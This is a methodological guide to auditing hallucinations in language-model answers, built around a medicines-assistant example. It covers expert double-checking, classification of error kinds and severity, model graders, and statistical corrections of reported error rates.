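|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second independent check | 1,000 | 167 | Errors that the first expert missed | Errors that both experts missed |
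| Adjudication of the experts' disputes | 40 | 7 | Which expert was right | Errors that both experts missed |
| Hidden test claims | 100 | 17 | How often each expert misses errors or raises false alarms | Which of the real verdicts are wrong |
| Review of a model's disputes | 69 | 12 | Errors that the expert missed and the model caught | Errors that both expert and model missed |

The second check is only worth doing if it is independent. In a pilot for DeepFact, second checkers from a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. Both experts also need to search for their own evidence. The people who rechecked Niwa and colleagues' labels did not do this.

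An adjudicator, usually a third expert, then settles the disputes. This takes little time in the medicines example because the experts disagree on only 4% of claims. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, 41% of the objective claims and 38% of the subjective ones needed a human tie-breaker. Adjudication can't correct a mistake that both experts made. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) assigned two physicians to most questions in a German medical benchmark and brought in another only if the first two failed to reach a majority. The physicians saw a reference answer, so a mistake in it could have misled both, and nobody would have reviewed the result.

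Some researchers report their results without settling the disputes. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in AI-written papers, reports results using the first annotator's labels, then again using only the claims on which both annotators agreed. This shows whether the conclusions depend on the disputed claims, but the second set of results leaves out the hardest cases. In the medicines example, dropping the 40 disputed claims would leave 30 errors in 960, a rate of 3.1%, whereas counting them all as errors would give 70 in 1,000, or 7%. The first annotator in *Beyond fabrication* also relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels. This quick check can expose carelessness, but someone with a mistaken belief will probably make the same mistake twice.

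Of the four remedies, only hidden test claims can detect a blind spot shared by everyone involved, provided the auditor knows the right answer. The auditor should report results for true and false claims separately, because a single accuracy figure depends on the mix of the two. Even then, 50 false claims give only a rough estimate. If an expert catches 40 of them, the 80% catch rate has a margin of error of 11 points. The auditor should spread the claims through the whole session, because the checkers in the DeepFact pilot became less attentive as they went on.

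Reviewing only the verdicts that a model disputes can find almost as many errors as having a second expert check every claim, with far fewer reviews. Suppose 83 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and one expert finds 50 of them without any false alarms. A model then disputes the expert's verdict on 23 of the 33 missed errors and on 46 of the 917 true claims. If the expert accepts correct and incorrect disputes at the same rates as the DeepFact experts did in their first audit, the review will add about 18 real errors and 8 false alarms. The total is then 68 real errors after 69 extra reviews, compared with 70 after a second expert checks all 1,000 claims. A less accurate model would wrongly dispute many more verdicts, because most of the claims are true.

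If there are too many disputes to review, the auditor can start with those in which the model is most confident. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that the more confidently a group of models disagreed with a label, the more likely the label was to be wrong. Old expert verdicts can contain many mistakes. Huang and colleagues compared their agent's verdicts with 200 from ExpertQA, whose specialists had only a few minutes per claim, and found 90 disagreements. New experts rechecked 30 of these without seeing either verdict and sided with the agent on 28, but they were allowed to use AI tools, which may have led them towards the agent's answer.

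Reviewing only disputed cases also overstates the model's accuracy. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) found that many apparent errors by GPT-4o and another model were annotators' mistakes. Correcting them would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%, but according to the study, that conclusion is premature because nobody had checked the cases where the model and the annotators agreed. Checking a random sample of the undisputed claims would help in principle, but in the medicines example about ten errors would remain among 881 undisputed claims, so a sample of 100 would contain only about one.

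The other danger is that experts defer to the model. A fluent explanation with several citations can be persuasive even when it is wrong, and a tired checker may accept it rather than investigate. Huang and colleagues warned their experts that both the agents and the experts made mistakes, and did not reveal how good each agent was. The experts still gave up a correct verdict in 4 of the 23 cases where the agent was wrong. Huang and colleagues also tried changing a verdict only if a second agent agreed with the change, but final accuracy was almost the same, at 90.2%.

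They also asked the experts to recheck the ordinary claims about a month later, and 92.7% of the verdicts matched the earlier ones. But the experts could see all the agents' verdicts and explanations while rechecking, so an expert who had deferred to the agents the first time could easily do so again.

To limit deference to the model, each expert should record a verdict and the evidence for it before seeing the model's. The auditor can then present both explanations without saying which is the model's, as Huang and colleagues did when they rechecked disputed labels in SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. To measure deference, the auditor can include some well-written challenges that are known to be wrong and count how many the experts accept.

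## Classifying errors by kind and seriousness

The heart drug digoxin has a narrow margin between a useful dose and a poisonous one. Suppose the medicines assistant gives a usual daily dose as 1.25 mg instead of 0.125 mg. In another answer, it correctly explains that digoxin slows the heart, but cites a textbook that does not exist. The wrong dose could kill someone, while the invented textbook would mostly waste the time of anyone who looked for it.

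Each error therefore needs two labels. One is its kind, which describes what went wrong and helps a developer work out how to prevent it. The other is its severity, or how much relying on the error could harm a reader. Mixing the two in a single list causes confusion. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of errors with NASA scientists, who at first used "misleading" as a label. The team later removed it because it described a possible consequence of many kinds of error rather than a kind of error.

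### Deciding the kind

Many errors fit more than one description. An old dose limit, for example, is both outdated and a wrong number. Two checkers are more likely to choose the same label if they ask the same questions in the same order and stop at the first yes:

| Question | Kind | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the claim depend on a source, study, drug or person that nobody can find? | Invented source or entity | "A 2018 trial in Bergen found that food halves the risk of stomach bleeding from ibuprofen" | There was no such trial |
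| Does it cite a real source that does not say this? | Unsupported citation | "The FDA's 2020 notice on pregnancy limits ibuprofen to 1,200 mg a day" | The limit is right, but the notice does not set it |
| Was it true at an earlier date? | Outdated | "The FDA advises pregnant women to avoid ibuprofen from week 30" | Since October 2020, the advice has applied from about week 20 |
| Does the evidence support a weaker version? | Overstated | "A daily aspirin prevents second heart attacks" | It lowers the risk |
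| Are the things it mentions real, but the link between them wrong? | Wrong relation | "Ibuprofen lowers the level of lithium in the blood" | It can raise the level |
| Would a different name, number or date make it true? | Wrong detail | "A usual dose of digoxin is 1.25 mg a day" | The decimal point is in the wrong place |
| Is there too little evidence to settle it? | Unverifiable | "Most pharmacists take their own ibuprofen with milk" | No survey seems to exist |
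| Does the whole answer leave out something that could change what the reader does? | Misleading omission | Giving the dose of ibuprofen to someone who takes warfarin, with no warning | The combination raises the risk of bleeding |

Inventions come first because there is no point in asking whether the results of a non-existent trial were exaggerated. "Outdated" comes before "wrong detail" because newer information can correct old advice but not a misplaced decimal point. The exact wording can change the label. "The FDA advises pregnant women to avoid ibuprofen from week 30" is outdated because it was once true. The same claim beginning "Since 2020, the FDA has advised" is a wrong detail because it was never true.

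A claim with an unsupported citation may still be true, as the 1,200 mg limit is, so the auditor should report such claims separately from false ones. If the claim is also false, the checker can add a second label for the factual error. Martin-Boyle and colleagues applied every label that fitted, which keeps more information, but the label totals then exceed the number of errors. Choosing one main label per error and noting any others avoids this.

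Omissions require a different procedure because there is no claim to label. A pharmacist who reads a fluent answer first may not notice what is missing, so it is better to list the essential warnings for each question beforehand and then check the answer for them.

Checkers should label each error while the evidence is still in front of them. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated an assistant built into patient records in Kenyan clinics. Reviewers found hallucinations in 50 of 1,469 responses. The researchers later tried to classify these by kind from the reviewers' comments, but could not classify 20 of them because the comments did not explain the problem well enough. Of the rest, 14 were misread drug names or abbreviations. In one, the assistant read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition".

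### Two tests for a citation

A checker has to find out whether a cited source exists and, if it does, whether it supports the claim. These problems need different remedies. In HalluHard, web search mostly solved the problem of nonexistent sources, but not that of real sources that don't support the claim.

To test whether a cited source exists, the checker should look up the title, authors, journal and identifier separately, since models often garble references to real papers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested a system that ran on Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model that is now old. The system gave real papers the wrong journals and authors, and referred to page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with only four tables. The checker can therefore record each source as "found as cited", "found with wrong details" or "not found". A wrong page number is a nuisance, but a reader can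 still find the paper, so only a source that nobody can find belongs under "invented".

To test whether a source supports a claim, the checker has to find the passage that backs it. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, collected 11,943 claims from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each citing a YouTube video, and excluded videos whose details they could not retrieve. Three other language models judged whether the video's transcript, title and description supported each claim. Depending on the judge and the subject, between 3.7% and 18.7% of claims lacked support. Few of these contradicted the video. Most either added a detail that it did not contain or stated its message more strongly than the video did.

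The checker needs to consult the whole source, including anything that isn't plain text. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello let one of the judges watch the videos in a follow-up with 997 of the claims, about half of which had failed the original test. About 125 more claims then counted as supported, roughly a quarter of those that had failed. In a medicines audit, the missing evidence could be in a dosing table or chart that a text search skips.

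Neither test shows whether the claim is true. The assistant's statement that digoxin slows the heart is correct even though the textbook it cites is invented, and an old leaflet may fully support the week-30 advice without making it correct. A complete record therefore has separate entries for whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true.

### What published schemes separate

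*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) defines six types of error that the model FAVA detects and corrects. An entity error is a single wrong name, number or date. A relation error is in the words that link two things, such as "raises" instead of "lowers". A contradictory sentence is wrong as a whole. The other three types are invented, subjective and unverifiable statements. Annotators applied these types to about a thousand answers from ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2, and found errors in most of them.

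These types describe the text, so a checker can apply them without knowing anything about the model. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts errors by probable origin. In a Type A error, the training data contained the right fact but the model failed to reproduce it. In a Type B error, the training data was wrong or the model took it out of context. Type C errors are fabrications with no apparent basis in the data. The study gave 14 models 10,923 prompts in nine areas, from programming to scientific references, and checked the answers automatically. In the worst area, even the best models got up to 86% of their facts wrong.

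A developer can use an error's presumed origin to decide whether to clean up the training data or work on the model's recall. Outside auditors can seldom do this. If the assistant gives the ibuprofen limit as 1,400 mg, the error might be Type B, if a website in the training data made the same mistake, or Type A, if none did. An auditor without the training data could only guess which type it is, and the risk to the reader is the same either way.

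In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compiled 11 types of error from earlier research. Seven concern faithfulness to the instructions or source, or consistency within the answer, and four concern facts about the world. They distinguish a fabricated entity, such as a trial that never took place, from a fictional attribution, such as an invented quotation from the FDA. The second is harder to catch with a quick search because the named source exists. They had GPT-4o insert errors of each type into correct text, so their test set of 2,248 items does not show how often each type occurs naturally.

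Martin-Boyle and colleagues instead started with experts' complaints about real answers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers and criticised the answers. They and a model developer then gave each complaint a short label. Of the 49 resulting labels, 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. The whole team reduced these to 20 error patterns in seven categories over three sessions. The scheme includes problems that FAVA's types would not cover, such as an answer that misreads the question. For example, one scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and received an account of their properties. The scientist said "None of it's wrong", but it did not answer the question.

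The most useful result for an auditor came when ten more NASA scientists tried the scheme. Each asked 12 questions about three of their own papers, commented freely on the answers, and then reviewed them again with a checklist of errors. Before seeing the checklist, all ten noticed misinterpretations, but only one noticed invented citation details. With it, eight found invented citation details according to the paper's table, although its text lists only five. Everyone used the checklist second, so some of the gain may have come from rereading. But detection of few other kinds of error improved nearly as much, which suggests that the scientists had not thought to check the references until they saw the checklist.

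A list of error types can also direct attention to the wrong errors. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM with questions about up to 300 documents on the American campaign to ban TikTok. Twelve of the 40 answers contained hallucinations. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which cites a source for its statements. These rates are rough because there were so few answers.

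Hagar and colleagues classified the errors using an existing scheme with categories such as wrong numbers and confused dates, but almost every error ended up under "miscellaneous". A few were fabricated quotations, but the models mostly went wrong by interpreting the documents too confidently. They described an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated this. They also presented one person's opinion as fact, restating a senator's view of TikTok as a plain statement about its dangers.

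The same could easily happen with medicines. If a doctor in a news article says that she avoids giving ibuprofen to patients over 70, an assistant might write that people over 70 should not take it. Under the sequence above, this error is an unsupported citation if the assistant cites the article and an overstatement if it does not. A large "miscellaneous" group suggests that the scheme does not suit the material. An auditor should try the labels on a few dozen errors first and add a category if the errors that fit no label have something in common.

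Three of the schemes can be compared with the sequence directly:

| Kind | FAVA | Xu and colleagues | Martin-Boyle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source or entity | Invented | Fabricated entity | Several types, including citation details and terminology |
| Unsupported citation | None | Fictional attribution | Reference confusion, source confusion |
| Outdated | None | None | None |
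| Overstated | None | None | None |
| Wrong relation | Relation | Factual inference error | Misinterpretation |
| Wrong detail | Entity | Factual recall error | Basic accuracy issues |
| Unverifiable | Unverifiable | Fictional attribution | None |
| Misleading omission | None | Information omission | Incomplete answer |

The matches are approximate. None of the three has a separate category for outdated claims. That gap hardly matters for questions about a fixed set of papers, but medical advice changes often enough that an audit of medicines needs such a category.

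### Scales of severity

Hagar and colleagues graded errors as mild, moderate or alarming. A mild error adds a questionable superficial detail to correct information. A moderate one is clearly false but plausible, and an alarming one is fundamentally distorted or completely made up. Of roughly 36 errors, half were moderate and five were alarming.

This scale measures how far a statement departs from the truth and ignores the harm it could do to someone who believes it. The invented digoxin textbook would be rated alarming because it is a complete fabrication. The tenfold overdose would probably be rated only moderate, even though it is the more serious error when the subject is medicines.

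*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) grades errors by their possible consequences for the patient. The study covered 450 notes, nearly all written by GPT-4 from transcripts of medical consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript and looked for relevant statements from it that the note had left out. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

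| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. An audit that ignored omissions would therefore have missed most of the major errors.

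Asgari and colleagues also sorted the hallucinations by kind: 43% were fabrications, 29% were negations, 17% mixed up unrelated topics and 10% invented a cause. In a negation, the note denied something relevant that the consultation had established. The researchers consider negations the most worrying kind, because a reader who has only the note cannot tell whether the denial is true.

The overall rate of 1.47% combines 18 set-ups with 25 notes each, so it does not describe any one system. One unsuccessful set-up produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations, while the best had one or two. The researchers repeatedly adjusted their instructions to the model and tested them on the same consultations, so the best results may not hold up on new consultations. They also worked for Tortus, a company whose product uses such instructions to write notes.

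For the major errors, Asgari and colleagues added a harm scale adapted from the rules for medical devices. Its five levels are minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic, depending on the injury and the number of patients. The death of one patient is "major", and several deaths are "catastrophic". "Major" is much worse here than in the two-level scale, where a changed prescription is enough to make an error major. Renaming one of the levels would avoid confusion when an auditor uses both scales.

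The next step combines harm with likelihood, which is rated on a scale from "very low" (fewer than 1% of notes) to "very high" (more than 90%). This scale may suit a clinic that produces a few dozen notes a day. But if the medicines assistant answered 10,000 questions a day and gave the wrong digoxin dose in one of every 200 answers, it would make that mistake 50 times a day, and the likelihood would still be rated "very low".

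The average harm score can be low even when hallucinations are common and some errors are serious. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits contained hallucinations. The average harm score across errors was only 0.57 out of 7, but three errors scored at least 4, the level for potential permanent harm. The number of errors at the top of the scale is more informative than the average, and an auditor should publish it before combining the levels into any weighted score.

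Kornblith found inaccuracies in 10% of GPT-4's summaries and hallucinations in far more. In a later trial reported by TechTarget, 20% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's hospital summaries had inaccuracies and 2% had hallucinations. Physicians rated 88% of those summaries as having no potential for harm. The newer model may well fabricate less, but part of the difference in error rates may come from how the studies classified errors, since a wrong dose could count as an inaccuracy in one and a hallucination in the other.

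A high error rate is hard to interpret without severity labels. A 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues evaluated Epic's IP Insights, a tool in hospital record software that summarises a patient's history. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an automatic detector split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 small facts and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated. Yesil Science describes all of the nearly 4,800 flagged facts as fabricated but does not break them down by kind or severity, so readers cannot tell from the rate alone how many could have hurt a patient.

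The detector adds its own uncertainty. Its labels matched physicians' on 96.95% of 295 facts and differed on nine. If they differed equally often elsewhere, the true rate could be as low as 9% (if all the differences were false alarms) or as high as 15% (if all were missed errors). That range is too narrow, because the 295 facts came from only five summaries. The rate is also not comparable with Asgari and colleagues' 1.47%, which doctors measured on whole sentences with a short transcript as the source.

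Some harmful advice contains no hallucination. In the Kenyan study, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, more than twice as many as had hallucinations. At least 65 of the 115 had no recorded hallucination. Severity labels attached only to false claims would miss these cases, so reviewers should also rate each answer as a whole.

For the medicines audit, four levels would probably be enough:

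| Level | What could happen if the reader acts on the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond a false belief | The wrong year for ibuprofen's first sale without a prescription |
| Minor | Lost time or money | An invented textbook that the reader tries to buy |
| Moderate | Harm that should soon pass | Advice to take more senna, a slow-acting laxative, if nothing happens within an hour |
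| Severe | Admission to hospital, lasting injury or death | A tenfold overdose of digoxin |

Raters also need to agree on which reader to imagine. Following a limit of 1,400 mg of ibuprofen would seldom hurt a healthy adult, since doctors prescribe larger doses, but it could be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. A workable rule is to picture the person who asked the question, including anything they revealed about themselves, and assume they follow the answer without checking it. Raters then choose the worst realistic outcome for that person. A hedge in the answer should not lower the rating, since readers may act on the answer anyway.

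### How well raters agree, and which labels to merge

Annotators find it easier to agree that something is wrong than to agree on the type of error. FAVA's annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 60% of the time on the exact type. Xu and colleagues report 81% agreement on an easier task, in which annotators knew which type of error GPT-4o was supposed to insert and only had to decide whether the example met the requirements.

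Agreement between raters also varies with the kind of error. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) studied medical answers from models that embed a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. The watermark sometimes caused odd mistakes, such as a nonexistent antibiotic called "naftifloxacin". A physician and a model judge counted the errors in 500 answers. Their kappa, or agreement beyond chance, was 0.75 for invented entities but 0.42 for real terms used wrongly. A rater can look up a name to check that it exists, but needs to understand pharmacology to notice that an answer attributes one drug's mechanism to another. Two physicians might agree more or less often than a physician and a model.

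Overstatement seems to be especially hard to pin down. Of the claims that Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's judges rejected, GPT-5.2 called most "overstated", while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast called most "unverifiable". It looks as if the judges gave the same errors different names, in which case merging the two labels would solve the problem. Converting the published percentages into shares of all claims gives a different picture. These are the figures for general-knowledge questions:

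| Judge | All unsupported claims | Unverifiable | Overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.0% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5% | 4.9% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7% | 5.7% | 11.3% |

The three judges found similar numbers of unverifiable claims, but GPT-5.2 also rejected many claims as overstated, most of which the other two must have accepted as supported. Merging "overstated" with "unverifiable" would not resolve that disagreement. Resolving it requires a clearer boundary between an overstatement and a fair summary, for example by calling a claim overstated only if the stronger wording could lead a reader to act differently.

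To find out which labels to merge, an auditor can have two experts independently classify the same errors and count how often they swap each pair. Suppose they do this for 100 errors, with four kinds to choose from:

| | B: detail | B: relation | B: overstated | B: invented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: detail | 24 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 35 |
| A: relation | 7 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 22 |
| A: overstated | 2 | 3 | 18 | 2 | 25 |
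| A: invented | 0 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| **Total** | 33 | 23 | 24 | 20 | 100 |

The experts agreed on 71 errors, with a kappa of 0.61. Both chose "invented" for 17 of the 21 errors that at least one of them gave that label. For "wrong relation", they agreed on only 12 of 33. More than half of all their disagreements (15) were between "wrong relation" and "wrong detail".

Merging those two labels raises agreement to 86% and kappa to 0.76. Merging "overstated" and "invented" would raise agreement to 74%, but kappa would fall slightly, to 0.60. Raw agreement rises whenever a merger removes a disagreement, so kappa is a better guide, since it tends to rise only if the raters were confusing the two labels.

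Xu and colleagues' results also give some support to merging details and relations. The model they trained to apply their error types often confused factual recall errors with factual inference errors, the types in their scheme closest to details and relations. It also often failed to recognise either type as an error, which merging would not fix.

Before merging two error labels, the auditor should consider how a developer would fix each kind of error. "Wrong detail" and "wrong relation" can usually share a label because a developer would fix them the same way. Outdated claims and wrong details should stay separate even if raters sometimes confuse them, because only outdated claims call for newer information. Clearer instructions would be a better way to reduce that confusion, perhaps by requiring the checker to record when the claim was last true. It also helps to keep the original labels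 in the data so that others can undo a merger.

There is much less evidence on how well raters agree about severity. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors rate each note but published no agreement figure, and Hagar and colleagues used only one annotator. The closest evidence comes from Rieff and colleagues, whose physician and model judge rated the difference in diagnosis between pairs of answers as none, minor or major, though a large difference in diagnosis isn't the same as harm to a patient. Their weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement of two levels more than a disagreement of one, was 0.65.

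In the medicines audit, two pharmacists could rate the severity of all 100 wrong claims in a few hours, so there is little reason to rely on one rater. If they can't reliably tell "none" from "minor", the auditor can merge those levels without losing much, but "severe" should remain separate. The whole audit may contain only three or four severe errors, and the pharmacists should discuss every claim that either of them rates as severe.

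## Using a model to check claims and correcting its mistakes

Having pharmacists check all 2,000 claims in the medicines audit could cost $50,000. A model grader, a language model that checks claims in place of a person, might do it for about $100. But even if a grader judges most claims correctly, the resulting error rate can be nearly twice the real one, so the auditor needs experts to check some of the grader's verdicts and then has to correct the overall error rate.

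### From the answer to a verdict

To check the answer about ibuprofen and week 30 of pregnancy, a typical grader takes four steps:

1. It splits the answer into self-contained claims.
2. It writes a query for each claim and sends it to a search engine.
3. It compares the claim with the results, which should include the FDA's notice about week 20.
4. It gives a verdict, in this case "contradicted".

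SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, was an early grader of this kind. It runs up to five Google searches per claim and reads the short extracts on the results page. Wei and colleagues tested it on about 16,000 facts that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled in the biographies, and it agreed with the annotators on 72%. The researchers then checked a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves, treating their own verdicts as correct. SAFE was right in 76 cases and the annotators in 19. The researchers concluded that a model could outperform crowdsourced human annotators at less than a twentieth of the cost.

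The researchers did not check the verdicts that SAFE and the annotators shared, but if all of them were right, SAFE's accuracy was about 93% and the annotators' about 77%. The comparison favoured SAFE because the annotators had judged each fact against Wikipedia, whereas SAFE and the researchers could search the whole web. A true fact missing from Wikipedia therefore counted as a human mistake. The annotators were also crowd workers, so the result is weak evidence of how SAFE would compare with specialists.

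In a later test, described in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three annotators the same access to the whole web and had them check 786 facts. SAFE matched the majority verdict on 84% of the facts and cost about 50 cents an answer. Their own grader, BAFE, matched it on 89% and cost about 7 cents an answer. BAFE checks a Wikipedia page first and runs a single web search only if the page does not support the fact. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SAFE's extra searches mostly returned duplicates, and that the extracts often lacked the context needed to judge a claim.

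Newer graders tend to read more of the evidence and more of the answer. For one set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model o3 listed the claims relevant to the question. Separate copies of o3 then took ten claims at a time, along with the full question and answer, browsed the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. Other researchers use several models. In *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a "clerk" extracts the claims, a "jury" of models in different roles searches for evidence and debates each claim, and a "judge" combines their votes. Ning and colleagues argue that a single grader makes systematic errors wherever its knowledge has gaps.

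### Three comparisons with people

OpenAI used a different grader, also with web access, to look for errors in GPT-5's answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. People independently judged the claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people had.

That is plausible, since the specialists in the DeepFact study missed about half of the planted errors when they worked alone. But OpenAI did not publish the number of claims or how many disagreements went each way, so nobody else can work out how many errors the grader missed or how many true claims it flagged. The 75% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because if people considered 5% of the claims wrong, a grader that flagged nothing would have agreed with them 95% of the time.

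*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed validation of a grader for political news. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set the general standards, and specialists with fact-checking experience wrote the rules for judging claims. A claim counted as "false" only if clear evidence contradicted it. All other claims, including ambiguous ones, counted as "true", so an invented trial that no source contradicts could pass as true. The researchers adjusted the grader, which was built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, until it followed the rules well on about 200 claims, and then tested it on about 300 new ones.

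At least two specialists labelled each test claim, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The specialists' agreement was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39). They mostly agreed on the facts but differed on how strictly to apply the rules, for example on whether there was enough support for a claim that "most states" see a legitimacy problem in the UN Security Council.

The grader had a precision of 69% and a recall of 75%, averaged over its "true" and "false" verdicts. Precision is the share of "true" or "false" verdicts that match the final labels, and recall is the share of true or false claims that get the right verdict. The published averages imply that the grader flagged about 77% of the false claims and accepted about 73% of the true ones. Roughly half of its flags were mistaken, even though the researchers had deliberately raised the share of false claims in the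 test to about a fifth.

Some of the grader's apparent mistakes were actually the experts' errors. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the grader had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the grader was right or the claim had an identifiable problem. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Counting these cases, Wilde and colleagues consider about 85% of the grader's flags correct or defensible. That figure combines real errors with ambiguous wording, so it does not show how many gold labels should change. The review also left out false claims that both the grader and the experts had called true.

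In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues audited the labels from VeriScore, the grader they had used to compare training methods. Two of them independently labelled 150 claims that VeriScore had marked "supported" and 150 it had marked "unsupported", without seeing its labels. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. VeriScore marks a claim "unsupported" whenever its search results don't support it, so a poor search can make a true claim look like an error.

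This can change a score considerably. In their comparison, the untrained model's biographies averaged 27.6 claims, of which VeriScore accepted 12.0, or 43%. If the audit's percentages applied to these biographies, about 17 of the claims would be supported, or 62%. This estimate is uncertain because the audit's percentages leave out the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were more than a fifth of the sample.

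### Correcting the reported rate

A grader's flags are bound to be less reliable than its passes when most claims are true, because even a small share of the true claims is a large number. Suppose a grader catches 80% of wrong claims (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of true ones (its specificity). In the medicines audit, where 5% of claims are wrong, it would give these verdicts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
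|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True claims | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 175 | 1,825 | 2,000 |

The grader classifies 94% of the claims correctly, but it flags 175 of the 2,000 claims as errors (8.75%), and 95 of those flags are mistaken.

The auditor can work backwards from the reported rate. It has two parts, the wrong claims that the grader catches and the true claims that it flags:

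reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders and show that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. The same grader overstates low error rates and understates high ones:

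| True error rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 86% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 54% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% | 9% |

Progress can therefore look smaller than it is. If a new version of the assistant cut its true error rate from 5% to 1%, the reported rate would fall by only about a third.

When errors are rare, the correction depends heavily on the specificity. If the auditor assumed a specificity of 93% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 2.4%, and at 97% it would be 7.5%. An auditor therefore has to measure specificity on many claims, which should resemble those in the audit.

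In NewsBench, Wilde and colleagues used their grader to compare four chatbots, and it flagged between 0.85% and 4.3% of the claims. Given the grader's sensitivity of 77% and specificity of 73% on the test claims, the formula turns a reported rate of 4.3% into an estimated true rate of minus 45%. If the grader had wrongly flagged 27% of true claims in the comparison, it would have flagged at least 27% of all claims. The test claims were probably much harder than ordinary ones, so the error rates measured on them do not apply to the comparison.

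The formula also fails when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for AI agents that carry out transactions, describes a batch in which the grader reported no errors, although its measured sensitivity to known kinds of failure was only about 20%. Without some human checking, a result of zero could mean either that the agents made no mistakes or that the grader missed them all.

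### Adding the average difference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes another correction, which adjusts the model's average verdict by the average difference between the model's verdicts and the experts' on a random subset of claims. This method doesn't require the model's sensitivity or specificity.

Suppose experts check a random 400 of the 2,000 claims and find 20 (5%) wrong. The grader flagged 35 (8.75%) of the same 400, so its rate is 3.75 percentage points higher than the experts'. If the grader also flagged 8.75% of the other 1,600 claims, the corrected rate is 8.75 − 3.75 = 5%.

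A refined version, known as PPI++, gives the grader less influence if it is inaccurate:

corrected rate = experts' rate + weight × (grader's rate on unchecked claims − grader's rate on checked claims)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to choose the weight that minimizes the margin of error. For this grader, that weight is about 0.36. If the grader flagged 9.75% of the unchecked claims instead of 8.75%, the original method would raise the estimate by one percentage point, and the weighted method would raise it by 0.36 points.

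The corrections have different margins of error. For the formula with sensitivity and specificity, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *e*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*m*₀ + *e*² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*m*₁] / (*se* + *sp* − 1)²

where *r* is the reported rate, *e* the corrected rate, *se* the sensitivity and *sp* the specificity. The grader alone judged *n* claims, and the experts checked *m*₀ true claims and *m*₁ wrong ones. For the average difference, the variance is *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* plus the variance of the grader-minus-expert difference divided by the number of claims the experts checked.

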